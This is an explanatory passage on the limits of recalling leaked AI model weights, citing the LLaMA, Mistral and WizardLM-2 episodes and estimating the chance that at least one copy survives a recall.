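Takedowns work on a Cobalt Strike server because victims' machines must be able to reach it over the internet, so investigators can find it too. A host or domain registry can then cut it off. But someone who runs stolen weights on their own computers doesn't need a public address, and the model can write an exploit without an internet connection.

Courts and police could still act against some of the people who sell or use a private copy. If a thief sells access to the model, the sales site is as exposed to legal action as Storm-2139's was. If the thief rents processors, as many criminals would have to, the cloud company can stop the job. Investigators can also take down the servers used in an attack planned with the model. These measures wouldn't work against a state that runs the weights in its own data centre.

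Developers have had little success removing leaked weights from public sites. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, using a file-sharing network in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. Meta sent takedown requests to websites such as GitHub, but the network had no central host that could delete the files. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. That July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

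Mistral, a French developer, hardly tried to take down its leaked model. In January 2024, an employee of one of its early customers leaked an older model, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark, but he publicly asked the uploader only to consider giving Mistral credit.

Withdrawing a model is no easier when the developer published it itself. In April 2024 a Microsoft team released WizardLM-2 and took it down almost immediately because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back online. The licence allowed them to share the model, so Microsoft had no copyright claim like the one Fortra used against cracked copies.

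A recall fails if even one person keeps a copy and shares it. Suppose 100 people download the weights before the developer removes them, and each has a 95 per cent chance of deleting the file when asked. The chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 per cent

Removing the weights from popular sites can still slow down people who don't know where else to look, or who are afraid that an unfamiliar download contains malware. A developer can give the sites a hash of each file so they can block exact copies automatically. A slight change to the file, such as storing the weights less precisely, changes the hash, and the site then has to recognise the model another way.
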